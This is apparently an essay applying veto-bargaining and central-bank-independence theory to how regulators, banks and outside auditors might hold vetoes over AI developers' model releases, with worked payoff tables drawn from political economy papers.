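Central banks also raise the question of how strict the outsider should be. A government that hands control of interest rates to an independent central bank gives up the power to create inflation when that would suit it. Once workers and employers have agreed on next year's wages, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper, so companies hire more people and produce more. A government that wants higher output is then tempted to allow some inflation. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output.

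Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A simplified version of his model shows why. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected when they set wages. Let s be a shock, such as a rise in oil prices, that hits after wages are set and is zero on average. Output relative to its normal level is x = π − πᵉ − s. The public wants zero inflation and output 1% above normal, so its loss is π² + (x − 1)². The banker minimises π² + w(x − 1)², where a smaller w means a stricter banker.

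The banker acts last and chooses the π at which π + w(π − πᵉ − s − 1) = 0. Since s is zero on average, people expect inflation of w, and they are right on average. Output is then −s/(1 + w), so a stricter banker does less to soften the shocks. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the results are:

| Banker | Average inflation | Standard deviation of output | Public's expected loss |
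|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's view (w = 1) | 1% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Stricter (w = 0.5) | 0.5% | 1.33 | 3.47 |
| Cares only about inflation (w = 0) | 0% | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Rogoff proved that the public is best served by a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does, but not only about inflation. The same reasoning supports an AI auditor that worries more about accidents than the developer does. An auditor with the developer's preferences would let unsafe models through for the same reasons the developer would, while one that cared only about accidents would block almost everything.

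*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared ratings of central bank independence in 16 rich countries with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3% a year. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent banks and inflation of about 8%. Independence showed no clear relation to growth, unemployment or the size of the swings in growth. It therefore seemed to lower inflation with no visible harm to the economy, which is a better result than Rogoff's model predicts.

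But countries choose how independent their central banks are. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation will probably vote for governments that avoid it, whatever the law says about the bank. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation caused both the independent banks and the low inflation. With 16 countries, it is very hard to tell these explanations apart. New Zealand's inflation fell after it made its bank independent in 1989, but inflation also fell in most of the rich world.

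The law may also be a poor guide to practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover rate of central bank governors was a better predictor.

Any future comparison of AI developers will have the same problem. If developers that accept an outside veto have fewer accidents, the veto may be the reason, or careful developers may have been more willing to accept one.

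### Guarantees in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding which groups have access to a guarantee. Andreoni (2018), in *Satisfaction Guaranteed*, did this with a version of the trust game. A buyer sends money to a seller, the experimenter multiplies it, and the seller decides how much to give back. Sellers could offer a guarantee that let a dissatisfied buyer undo the trade. The guarantee gives the buyer a package veto over the result, with the situation before the trade as the fallback.

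Suppose the buyer sends 10 and the experimenter triples it to 30. Without a guarantee, a selfish seller keeps all 30, so a buyer who foresees this sends nothing. With a guarantee, the seller has to return at least 10, or the buyer will cancel and the seller will get nothing. If both are selfish, the seller returns just over 10 and keeps nearly 20. A selfish seller should therefore always offer the guarantee. Real buyers often turn down a share they find insulting, even at a cost to themselves, so a sensible seller would return somewhat more than 10.

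Andreoni found that the guarantee increased trade, as the theory predicts. More trade raises joint earnings in this game because the experimenter multiplies whatever the buyer sends.

Offering a guarantee, like accepting a veto in the release game, may also be evidence that the seller is honest, but only if sellers are free not to offer one. If a government required every AI developer to accept a veto, customers would be protected but would learn nothing about a particular company from its acceptance.

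### From loans to AI models

The buyer in the laboratory knows exactly what the seller gave back and can cancel at once. Lenders to a government wait longer, but they find out every year whether it has paid the interest. Both can stop dealing with someone who cheats, and they lose no more than they put in. But a severe AI accident could harm people who never dealt with the developer, and no refund would undo the harm. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download also can't recall the copies.

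Because severe accidents are rare, it is also hard to learn whether a veto works. Suppose lenders think a government is equally likely to be reliable, with a 2.5% chance of default each year, or unreliable, with a 25% chance. After 20 years without a default, they should be more than 99% sure that it is reliable. Now suppose a bank thinks an AI auditor is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each approved release carries a 0.1% chance of a severe accident under a good auditor and 1% under a bad one. After 20 releases without an accident, the bank should be only about 55% sure that the auditor is good.

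The bank would need hundreds of uneventful releases to become as confident as the lenders. Models also change so much between generations that early releases may be poor evidence about later ones. Customers will therefore have to judge an auditor largely by things that happen more often, such as whether it finds flaws that other testers later confirm, and whether it has ever blocked a model that the developer badly wanted to release. An auditor could do well on both and still miss the most serious failure.

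## Vetoes over a whole proposal and vetoes over single parts

In the release game, a release was a single yes-or-no question. A real release plan has many parts, such as who may use the model, what it may do for them and how much the developer will spend on safeguards. A regulator could have a package veto over the whole plan or an item veto over the separate parts. An item veto can leave both the regulator and the developer worse off than a package veto would, even though it lets the regulator do everything a package veto does and more.

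### The president's item veto

In the 1990s, President Bill Clinton wanted an item veto over the US federal budget. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff use this dispute as an example in *The Art of Strategy*, and *Backward Reasoning Over Decision Trees* (Alexander, 2012) works through it with numbers. Clinton would gain 10 from higher domestic spending and lose 5 from higher military spending. The Republican Congress would gain 10 from higher military spending and lose 5 from higher domestic spending. If both kinds of spending stay low, both sides get 0. If Clinton rejects the budget, voters blame both sides and each loses 2.

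Congress moves first. If Clinton has only a package veto, he will reject a budget that raises military spending alone, because it is worth −5 to him and deadlock is worth −2. He will accept a budget that raises both, which is worth 5 to him. Congress proposes that budget because it is also worth 5 to Congress, more than anything else he would sign.

If Clinton has an item veto, he can strike the military increase from that same budget, which would give him 10 and Congress −5. Congress foresees this and keeps domestic spending low. Clinton would strike any military increase it proposed, so both sides get 0.

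The extra power leaves Clinton 5 worse off because it changes what Congress sends him. Alexander notes that Clinton might do better if he could make the Republicans trust him. But a bare promise to leave the military increase alone wouldn't be credible, because he would gain 5 by breaking it once the budget arrived.

The political scientist Thomas Schwartz called this kind of result the veto paradox. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, describes a similar problem with an even stronger power, the executive's power to rewrite a bill. If the legislature expects the executive to turn its bill into something it likes less than the current law, it sends no bill, even when both sides would prefer some new law. The executive could solve the problem by credibly promising not to rewrite the bill.

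### The same game with an AI developer

The example can be adapted to AI using illustrative payoffs, since nobody has measured real ones. A developer wants to release a model, which would be worth 10 to the developer and −5 to the regulator because of the risks. The regulator wants the developer to protect the model against theft and monitor how its own staff use it. These measures would be worth 10 to the regulator and −5 to the developer, whether or not the model is released. If the regulator rejects a plan outright, both sides lose 2 from the resulting dispute.

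| Regulator's power | What the developer proposes | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Release without the measures | 10 | −5 |
| Package veto | Release with the measures | 5 | 5 |
| Item veto | Neither | 0 | 0 |

A developer facing a package veto includes the safety measures because the regulator would reject a release without them. If the regulator has an item veto instead, it would keep the measures and strike the release, so the developer offers nothing.

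The regulator does best with the package veto, while the developer does best with no veto, as long as customers already trust it. If customers refuse to deal with the developer unless someone can block its releases, as the bank did in the release game, the developer gets 0 without a veto. A package veto that persuades them raises its payoff to 5, while an item veto leaves it at 0. Both the developer and the regulator would then choose the package veto.

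### When the item veto does no harm

The item veto hurts both sides only if the regulator would gain by striking the release and keeping the safety measures. If the regulator gains even slightly from the release, perhaps because hospitals need the model, it won't strike the release. But then neither veto secures the safety measures, because the developer can propose a release without them, knowing that the regulator prefers that to no release.

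Striking the release raises the regulator's payoff from 5 to 10. If the burden of striking it, such as having to defend the decision in court, is greater than 5, the regulator will leave the plan unchanged. The outcome is then the same as under a package veto, provided that the burden of rejecting a whole plan is still only 2.

Safety measures are sometimes useless without the release. For example, filters on what the public can ask the model achieve nothing unless the developer releases it. In that case, the regulator would get 0 by striking the release and 5 by approving the whole plan, so it approves the plan.

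The law can also tie the parts together. One commenter on Alexander's post suggested that the two sides could agree to include one spending increase only if the other survived. Many licences already work this way, since their conditions bind only a company that uses the licence. If the developer can refuse the licence and drop the measures, the regulator can't block the release and still keep the measures.

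Whether the safety measures stay tied to the release depends on what counts as an item. Commenters brought up Wisconsin, where governors used to strike individual letters from spending bills to form new words. The state banned that in 1990, but governors could still strike whole words. A regulator with that power could strike the clause that made the safety measures depend on the release.

### When the package veto is worse

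A regulator with a package veto gets its measures only if it would prefer deadlock to a release without them. Suppose its payoff from deadlock is −6, perhaps because the government fears falling behind another country. The regulator would then accept the release without the measures, for a payoff of −5. With an item veto, it could strike the release and get 0.

The developer can also exploit something that both sides want. *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) analyses this with two political parties. Each party has projects that give it a gain of B and the other party a loss of 1 − B, where B is between ½ and 1. Alexander's 10 and 5 correspond to a B of 2/3, with both values multiplied by 15. Another project benefits both parties, and whichever party writes the bill can combine it with projects that the other dislikes. President Obama accused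 Republicans of this kind of hostage-taking in 2013, when they refused to raise the limit on government borrowing without cuts to benefit programmes.

In the AI example, suppose the developer could also fix a security hole in a model that people already use, and the fix is worth 6 to each side. As in Fox and Polborn's model, the only effect of rejecting a plan is now losing what was in it. The developer proposes the fix and the release, without the measures. The regulator gets 6 − 5 = 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so it accepts. The developer gets 16, the same as if the regulator had no veto.

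The table gives the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

| Regulator's power | Fix worth 4 to each side | Fix worth 6 to each side |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 14, −1 | 16, 1 |
| Package veto | 9, 9 | 16, 1 |
| Item veto | 4, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Alternating item veto | 9, 9 | 11, 11 |

Under the package veto, a more valuable fix makes the regulator much worse off. The regulator loses 5 from the release. If the fix is worth only 4, the regulator would reject a plan containing only the fix and the release, so the developer has to include the measures. If the fix is worth more than 5, the developer can leave them out. Fox and Polborn find that if the shared project is valuable enough, the party writing the bill can even add projects that cost the other party more than they bring in.

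The last row is a proposed procedure in which the regulator strikes some parts, the developer may then strike some of what is left, and they take turns until one stops or nothing remains. If the regulator strikes the release, the developer will strike the measures, which leaves only the fix. The regulator would get 6 from that and 11 from the full plan, so it strikes nothing. The developer can't gain by leaving the measures out of its plan either, because the regulator would then strike the release.

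Fox and Polborn know of no country that uses this procedure, but Colombia, Panama and Paraguay have something similar. If the executive strikes part of a bill there, the rest becomes law only if the legislature approves it in a separate vote. In the AI example, the procedure works when the fix is worth 4, because if the regulator struck the release, the developer would get 4 − 5 = −1 from what was left and would refuse it. When the fix is worth 6, the developer would get 6 − 5 = 1 and accept, so the regulator could keep the fix and the measures without allowing the release. The developer would therefore propose only the fix. It could avoid the problem by submitting the fix separately, although that becomes harder as the number of parts grows.

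### Objections from real politics

Congress gave President Clinton the item veto in 1996, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. Two years was too short to learn much, but governors in many US states have long had item vetoes. Fox and Polborn report that a large body of research has found little effect on state spending. If both sides always behaved as in Alexander's example, spending would be lower where the governor has an item veto.

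Commenters on Alexander's post suggested several reasons why real politics might differ from the example. One was that the president and Congress shared some goals, such as cutting wasteful spending. Developers and regulators also share some goals. For example, a developer worried about theft may protect its model without being asked.

Another reason was that the two sides would have to negotiate again, so a president who struck a project this year could expect trouble over next year's budget. Brookings' *Line Item Veto Little Beef and Mostly Bun*, a commentary from the period, predicted that Congress would fight for its larger priorities by every means it had, and doubted that Congress would have let Clinton strike the extra $7 billion it had just given the Pentagon. Fox and Polborn show that an item veto can even make cooperation easier to sustain, because both sides do so badly when cooperation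 breaks down.

The example also treats Congress as one player, although it has 535 members who answer mainly to their own voters. Each member wants projects for the home district, even if all of them would prefer lower spending overall. The commenter who raised this point thought an item veto would give one person both the power and the incentive to deal with the problem. A large AI company may have a similar problem. Suppose ten product teams each want to add a feature that would benefit their own team by 3 but harm the company by 5 through added risk. If all ten succeed, the company has a net loss of 20. An auditor that can strike single features could prevent this loss without blocking the whole product.

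The holder of an item veto can also use it to get something unrelated. Miller notes that a president who wanted more spending could use the item veto to extract it from Congress through threats and promises. A regulator could similarly threaten to strike a harmless feature unless the developer agreed to something else. The threat's effectiveness depends partly on how much the developer has already spent.

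### Vetoes that come after the investment

One commenter, cousin_it, found the budget example too complicated and suggested one about a pie. Alice can bake a pie, but she has to give Bob half. The ingredients cost her 2 and the pie is worth 10, so if she bakes it, she gains 3 and Bob gains 5. If Bob could take the whole pie, he would do so once she had baked it, and she would lose 2. She would therefore not bake, and Bob would get nothing instead of 5.

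Economists call this hold-up. One side has to invest first, and the other can then use its power to take the return. An investor who expects this won't invest.

The order of events can turn a package veto into something like an item veto. Suppose the developer has to put its safety measures in place before the regulator decides on the release. The regulator then already has the benefit of the measures, which is worth 10 to it. Approving the release would lower that to 5, while rejecting it would subtract only 2, leaving 8. The regulator would therefore reject the release, and the developer, expecting this, would never adopt the measures.

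Training a model is also an investment. Suppose training costs 6 and the release brings in 10. The developer can't recover the 6 after training, so it would then accept any new demand that cost it less than 10 if refusing meant losing the release. If it expects demands that cost more than 4, it won't train the model. Society loses from this only if the model's benefits would have outweighed its risks.

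A regulator can reduce the problem by committing in advance to approve any model that passes certain tests. If the developer thinks it has a 0.7 probability of passing, the measures cost it 5 and give it an expected 7 from the release, so it pays for them. It would do so at any probability above 0.5. But the regulator would then have to approve the model even if a danger showed up that the tests didn't cover.

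### A limited number of vetoes

Another way to restrain a veto holder is to limit how many vetoes it has. *A sequential selection game with vetoes* (Alpern, Gal and Solan, 2010) studies two players who interview job candidates one at a time. They hire a candidate if at least one of them accepts and the other doesn't use a veto. Each starts with a fixed number of vetoes. The paper shows that a player can prefer the other to have an extra veto, and can gain by giving one away.

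In a hypothetical example, a developer and a regulator are choosing an outside auditor. Both know in advance what each candidate is worth to each of them and the order of the interviews. Appointing nobody is worth 0 to both.

| Candidate | Value to the developer | Value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 10 | 1 |
| Fourth | 6 | 8 |

Suppose the developer has one veto and the regulator has none. If they reach the third candidate, the developer will accept and the regulator will get only 1. To avoid this, the regulator accepts the first candidate. The developer could veto that candidate, but the regulator would then accept the second, who is even worse for the developer. So the developer lets the first appointment stand and gets 2.

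If the developer gives its veto to the regulator, the regulator turns down the first two candidates and waits for the fourth, because it can veto the third. The developer then gets 6. The result is the same if the developer keeps its veto and the regulator receives one from elsewhere. In both cases, the regulator no longer has to accept an early candidate to avoid a worse one later.

Lawyers can face a similar choice in American trials, where each side may dismiss a certain number of potential jurors without giving a reason. *The donation paradox for peremptory challenges* (Kadane, Stone and Wallstrom, 1999) proves that a side can sometimes get a more favourable jury by giving one of these challenges to its opponent.

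A player may also try to make the other side use up its vetoes. Alpern and Gal (2009), in *Analysis and design of selection committees*, find that a committee member may vote for a candidate they would prefer not to hire, so that the other member has to use a veto. A developer could do something similar to a regulator that may block only one release a year. Suppose the developer wants to release a model with a payoff of 10 for itself and −8 for the regulator. If it submits only that model, the regulator blocks it. But if it also submits a model with a payoff of 1 for itself and −12 for the regulator, the regulator has to use its block on the second model, and the first goes through.

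Results like these don't mean that fewer vetoes are usually better. Alpern and Gal find that more vetoes lead to better hires for the firm when the candidates' values follow a uniform distribution, meaning that every value in a range is equally likely. They had to choose a different distribution to find a case where more vetoes led to worse hires.

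## How far the veto holder's preferences may differ from the developer's

A developer and an auditor can agree that a model should be released but disagree about how widely. The auditor might want a few hundred vetted customers to have it first, while the developer wants to sell it to everyone. How much a package veto restrains the developer then depends on how far apart their preferences are and on what happens if the auditor refuses.

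### One proposal, accepted or refused

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Its setting is American school districts where officials propose a budget and voters can only approve or reject it. The officials usually want to spend more than most voters do. Since nobody else can propose a budget, voters who would prefer a different one must still choose between the officials' proposal and the fallback, which may be last year's budget or no money at all.

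The same model applies to a release plan. Suppose 0 means no release, 10 means unrestricted release to everyone, and narrower or better guarded releases fall in between. The developer's ideal point, the outcome it likes best, is 10, and the auditor's is 3. Each side's payoff falls by 1 for every unit away from its ideal point. The developer makes one proposal, and if the auditor vetoes it, the fallback is 0.

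No release is 3 steps below the auditor's ideal point, so the auditor will accept any proposal up to 3 steps above it, that is, up to 6. The developer proposes 6. The veto lowers the outcome from 10 to 6, but the auditor is no better off than if the developer had released nothing. The developer keeps the whole gain from the agreement because only the developer can make proposals.

If the auditor's ideal point is v, somewhere between 0 and 5, the outcome is 2v. An auditor above 5 accepts a full release, so its veto doesn't restrain the developer, even though an auditor at 6 would much prefer a narrower release. An auditor at 0 rejects any release.

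The auditor never uses its veto in this game, because the developer knows what it will accept. Cameron and McCarty (2004) conclude in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* that nobody can judge a veto's strength from how often its holder uses it. An auditor at 3 and an auditor at 9 would both approve everything they received, but the developer would send them very different plans.

The outcome changes if somebody else can overturn the veto, as two thirds of the US Congress can overturn the president's. If an appeals board with an ideal point of 4 could overrule the auditor, the developer would propose 8, which the board would support and the auditor could not block.

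### What happens after a refusal

Suppose the developer already sells an older model, which counts as 2 on the scale and stays on sale if the auditor vetoes the new one. A veto now leaves the auditor only 1 step from its ideal point of 3, so it accepts nothing above 4.

| Fallback | What an auditor at 3 accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Only 3 | 3 |
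| 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the developer likes the fallback at least as much as anything the auditor would accept, so it leaves things as they are.

When the fallback is below the auditor's ideal point, a worse fallback lets the developer get more. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. Romer and Rosenthal expected the same pattern in Oregon, where, without a vote, a school district could raise an amount based on its 1916 spending. Districts that had spent little in 1916 had a fallback close to zero, so the model predicts that they would later spend more than otherwise similar districts. According to Cameron and McCarty, later research on various institutions has supported many predictions of models like this one.

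The developer therefore has a reason to make the fallback worse. If it withdraws the old model before submitting the new one, it lowers the fallback from 2 to 0 and raises the outcome from 4 to 6. Approvals that expire can have a similar effect. In the 1970s, Congress considered reviewing federal programmes from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal objected that an agency whose programme most people couldn't do without could use the threat of a zero budget to get more money. A licence that lapses gives a developer more to lose by defying the auditor, but it may also strengthen the developer's bargaining position once hospitals or the army depend on its model.

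In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the officials can't change it. An agreement on an AI veto would need a similar rule, such as one that keeps the old model available until the auditor approves a successor.

### The cheapest auditor the partner will trust

Suppose the fallback is 0 and a bank's ideal point is 4. The bank prefers any release up to 8 to no release. As in the release game, it must commit before the developer makes a proposal, so it cooperates only if it expects the auditor to hold the developer to 8 or less. If the bank refuses, the developer gets nothing. The table shows each side's gain compared with no release.

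| Auditor's ideal point | Developer's proposal | Developer's gain | Bank's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 10 | 0, because the bank refuses | 0 |

The developer does best with an auditor at 4, the most lenient one that the bank will still trust. Giving that auditor a veto raises the developer's gain from 0 to 8, while giving it to an auditor at 1 would raise the gain only to 2, so most of the gain here comes from the choice of auditor.

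The bank gains nothing from an auditor at 4, who wants exactly what the bank wants, because the developer can push any auditor below 5 twice as far as that auditor would like to go, in this case to 8. The bank would rather have a stricter auditor at 2, whom the developer can push only to 4. Rogoff's case for a strict central banker leads to similar advice for a different reason.

The bank also has to know where the auditor stands. If the bank can't tell an auditor at 4 from one at 5, the developer will appoint the one at 5 and release everything. The bank can work this out, so it has reason to distrust any auditor the developer chooses.

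*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how much damage this suspicion can do. Its example is about policies but applies equally well to auditors. Appointing a candidate with leniency x gives the developer a gain of x and the bank a gain of 2 − x. The average x is 1, and about 86% of candidates would benefit both sides, but a few are extremely lenient. The developer knows each candidate's x, but the bank doesn't.

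With only one candidate, the bank expects to gain 1 and agrees. If the developer can choose among three, it picks the most lenient, whose x averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and the bank still expects a small gain. A fourth candidate raises the average to 2.08, so the bank refuses and the developer gets nothing.

Even when the bank can sometimes judge for itself, it still rejects most nominees who would be good for both sides. With eight candidates and a one-in-four chance that the bank can assess the nominee, the developer nominates somebody good for both sides about 84% of the time, but the bank accepts only about 34% of nominees. It can't simply trust the developer, because the developer would then nominate very lenient candidates more often.

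The developer would do better to nominate one of the eight candidates at random, because a bank that couldn't judge the nominee would then always accept. The developer's expected gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the bank's from 0.10 to 1.03. The developer's expected gain would be higher still, at 1.47, if it could bind itself to nominate only candidates who benefit both sides. It could also let the bank pick from a list, but the list has to be long compared with the pool of candidates, because a short one can make agreement less likely than a single nomination would.

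Ali and colleagues see similar suspicion in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. President Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate, and his critics suspected that its promise of mutual defence was a way of taking power from Congress. The paper suggests that senators might have trusted him more if he had involved them earlier. A developer could likewise let its main customers help choose the auditor.

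Those customers could also ask for a second auditor of their own. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) shows that when every member of a group has a veto, the member least willing to let a proposal pass determines how far it can go. With one auditor at 4 and another at 2, the developer can get only 4. Adding auditors more lenient than the one at 4 wouldn't change that.

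### When the developer can't tell what the auditor will accept

Now suppose the developer knows only that the auditor's ideal point is equally likely to be 1 or 4. Either auditor would accept a proposal of 2, but only the one at 4 would accept 8. Proposing 8 gives the developer 0.5 × 8 = 4 on average, compared with a certain 2 from proposing 2, so it proposes 8 and the auditor vetoes the plan half the time.

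The gamble is worthwhile under Cameron and McCarty's formula as long as the chance that the auditor is strict is below (4 − 1)/(4 − 0), or 75%. Vetoes become more likely as the expected distance between the two sides grows. A veto is a sign that the developer has misjudged the auditor, and it leaves the developer worse off. If the developer had known which auditor it faced, it would have proposed 2 or 8 as appropriate and gained 5 on average.

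The developer can't reliably learn the auditor's preferences by asking. An auditor at 4 gets 8 if the developer knows its preferences, but would get 2 if the developer mistook it for the strict one. Since 2 is closer to what it wants, it has a reason to sound strict. Cameron and McCarty describe a model of presidential veto threats, by the economist Steven Matthews, in which only a president who is content with Congress's favourite bill can believably say so, and all the others make the same threat. An auditor's public statements about how tough it will be are therefore poor evidence, unless it says it agrees with the developer.

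The veto holder may also veto an early plan that it would prefer to no release at all, to look strict when the next one comes. One of the models in Cameron and McCarty's review predicts that Congress will respond to this tactic by sending a new president more agreeable bills at first. A developer might do the same with a new auditor.

The developer can also offer the auditor several plans and let it choose. If the developer offers 2 and 6, the strict auditor picks 2. The auditor at 4 is indifferent, since each is 2 steps away, but would pick a plan slightly below 6 over 2. The table gives the developer's expected gain.

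| What the developer offers | Strict auditor 50% likely | Strict auditor 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Only 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Only 8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| A choice between 2 and 6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

If the strict and lenient auditors are equally likely, the choice gives the developer as much as the gamble and avoids every veto. The choice is better if the strict auditor is more likely, but the developer does best by offering only 8 if the lenient one is. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, find more generally that a proposer typically offers a choice, but gives the veto holder less freedom when the two are more likely to agree. A wide choice of plans may therefore mean that the developer expects serious opposition.

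### Trying again after a veto

A developer whose plan the auditor has blocked would normally revise it and try again. If both sides know each other's preferences, further attempts don't change the outcome. An auditor at 3 gains nothing by vetoing a proposal of 6 in the hope of getting 4 next time, because backward induction shows that the developer will propose 6 in every round. The political scientist David Primo proved this for a single fixed proposer, even when the number of rounds is unlimited.

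When the developer doesn't know the auditor's position, repeated proposals can help either side. Suppose the auditor is at 4 with a probability of 25% and at 7 with a probability of 75%. If the developer knew which, it would get 8 from the first and 10 from the second. If it doesn't know, it can ask for 10 and come down to 8 after a veto, but an auditor at 7 prefers 8 to 10 and will veto 10 if it expects the developer to come down soon. The developer then ends up with about 8 from either auditor.

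Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found a way around this, which they call leapfrogging. The developer first proposes just under 4. An auditor at 4 accepts, because this is almost exactly what it wants. An auditor at 7 vetoes it and waits for 10, which it likes about as much as 4. After a veto, the developer knows that the auditor is at 7, so it can insist on 10 without worrying about an auditor that would turn 10 down for good.

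On average the developer gets close to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5, which is more than 8. The developer gains from this method if the probability that the auditor is at 7 is above two thirds. The method also has the odd result that the auditor blocks a narrow release and then approves a much wider one. An outsider could easily take the first veto as proof that the auditor is strict.

Their general theorem says that the developer can do almost as well as if it could commit itself in advance to a whole series of proposals. It holds under several conditions:

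- Both sides are patient, and an accepted proposal is final.
- The auditor's payoff falls with the square of the distance from its ideal point. That point can lie anywhere in a range that ends at or below the developer's.
- If the developer could offer a choice of plans just once, its best offer would include everything from some minimum up to its own ideal point.
- The game has an equilibrium.

The theorem shows only that such a result is possible. Under plausible conditions, the same game has another equilibrium, in which the developer makes a high first proposal and then concedes quickly. The auditor then gets nearly its own ideal point, unless that point is extreme. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner think that which equilibrium occurs depends on norms, and they suggest laboratory experiments. Until someone runs them, it is hard to say whether a developer benefits from being able to resubmit.

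An approved AI release may become the fallback for the next version, so it is doubtful that each decision can be treated as final. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) examine a legislature in which each successful proposal replaces the previous fallback. If there are enough ways to vary the policy, whoever makes the proposals always eventually gets their favourite outcome, wherever the process starts. A single auditor is better protected, because once the fallback is 6, an auditor who prefers 3 will approve nothing above 6. A committee that decides by majority could be more vulnerable, since different members may support different steps.

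Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, find that when the fallback moves, a player with a permanent veto sometimes gains by giving the others more say over proposals, because this can stop them from cooperating against it. A regulator facing several developers might gain in the same way.

### Why an auditor may hold back

An auditor sometimes lets through a plan it would rather block because it will need the developer's cooperation later. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, a member that opposes a proposal does not veto it as long as the immediate gain from blocking is no greater than the future loss blocking would cause, discounted for delay and for the chance that the relationship ends.

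In the simplest version of the model, two members take turns making proposals, and each needs the other's consent. For example, an AI developer might propose releases and a regulator might propose new tests. A proposal of size x raises the proposer's payoff by x and lowers the other side's by x. Using a veto lowers the vetoing side's payoff by 0.5, perhaps through legal fees and bad publicity. In a single round, each side would accept proposals of size 0.5 or less and veto larger ones.

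If the rounds continue indefinitely and each counts for 80% as much as the one before, the two sides can sustain proposals of up to 0.9. A side that accepts such a proposal loses 0.9 now, gains 0.9 on its own turn, and keeps alternating between the two. Its total discounted loss is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, the same as the cost of a veto. In general, the limit is c(1 + δ), where c is the cost of a veto and δ is the weight on the next round. This requires both sides to expect that after a veto they would pass only empty proposals.

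This threat fails if the two sides can freely redesign their proposals. After a veto, whoever moves next could propose 0.5 instead of something empty, and the other side would accept. Since neither side would carry out the punishment, neither fears it, and proposals above 0.5 no longer pass. The threat can survive if the rules allow only the original demand or an empty proposal, if they set a minimum size for proposals, or if changing a proposal is difficult enough.

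A bank that relies on the veto benefits when this threat fails. The regulator would have blocked a release of 0.9 on its merits, and allowed it only to avoid conflict with the developer. If the developer can easily revise its plans, the regulator no longer has that reason to refrain from vetoing. The developer loses its largest releases but also avoids the most demanding tests. If the developer always makes the proposals, as it does in most auditing arrangements, the auditor never gets a turn to propose, so it will refrain from vetoing only if it has something else to lose.

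An approval also doesn't show whether the auditor liked the plan, thought a fight wasn't worth the trouble, or feared for the relationship. Van Elteren and Kleshnina tested how stable such agreement is by simulating players that learn by trial and error. In a setting where relationships usually last a long time, 1,000 pairs each played two million rounds. By the end, proposals passed about 95% of the time, but only 0.3% of the pairs had learned rules that neither player could gain by breaking in any situation. Most of the flaws were in the rules for what to do after a dispute, which the players had rarely experienced.

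The figure depends on the players' initial expectations. When they began with high expectations of every action, they agreed about 77% of the time, and up to 39% of the pairs had sound rules. The researchers didn't fit the simulation to any real institution. Still, years of smooth approvals may be weak evidence of how a developer and an auditor would handle their first serious conflict.

Under the Antarctic Treaty, any of the governing countries at a meeting can block a decision. Among 366 proposals made since 1991, 80% of those to revise an existing arrangement were adopted at the first meeting where they came up, compared with 38% of those for something new. In 2025, for example, the countries approved a revised plan, co-sponsored by China, for one colony of emperor penguins, while China continued to oppose special protection for the species as a whole.

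One explanation is that a revision goes only a little beyond what everyone has already accepted. But the treaty also requires regular reviews of many plans, and only plans that have already passed once can be revised. Delay explains part of the gap. Among the proposals that the researchers could follow for two meetings, 97% of the revisions and 83% of the new ones succeeded. An AI auditor could build a similar record of agreement if the developer mostly sent it small updates.

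## When the auditor knows something the developer does not

In the release game, the developer granted a veto to win the bank's trust. A veto can also help a developer that has no partner to convince. If the auditor can tell safe models from unsafe ones and the developer cannot, the auditor can use the veto to block the unsafe ones.

### What the auditor's knowledge is worth

Suppose a model is safe with probability 0.6, and releasing it is worth 10 to the developer if it is safe and −12 if it is unsafe. Unlike in the release game, an unsafe release hurts the developer itself, perhaps because it has to pay for the damage. If the developer releases the model without knowing whether it is safe, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If an auditor with the same interests blocks every unsafe model and no safe one, the developer's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

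If the auditor misjudges a share e of safe models and the same share of unsafe ones, the developer expects 6(1 − e) − 4.8e = 6 − 10.8e. This is more than the 1.2 it expects without an auditor as long as e is below about 0.44. An auditor that blocks everything leaves the developer with 0, which is worse than having no auditor.

The developer can tolerate less error when it is already fairly sure that the model is safe:

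| Probability that the model is safe | Developer's expected payoff on its own | With an accurate auditor | Highest error rate at which a veto pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 (it holds the model) | 4.0 | 36% |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% |
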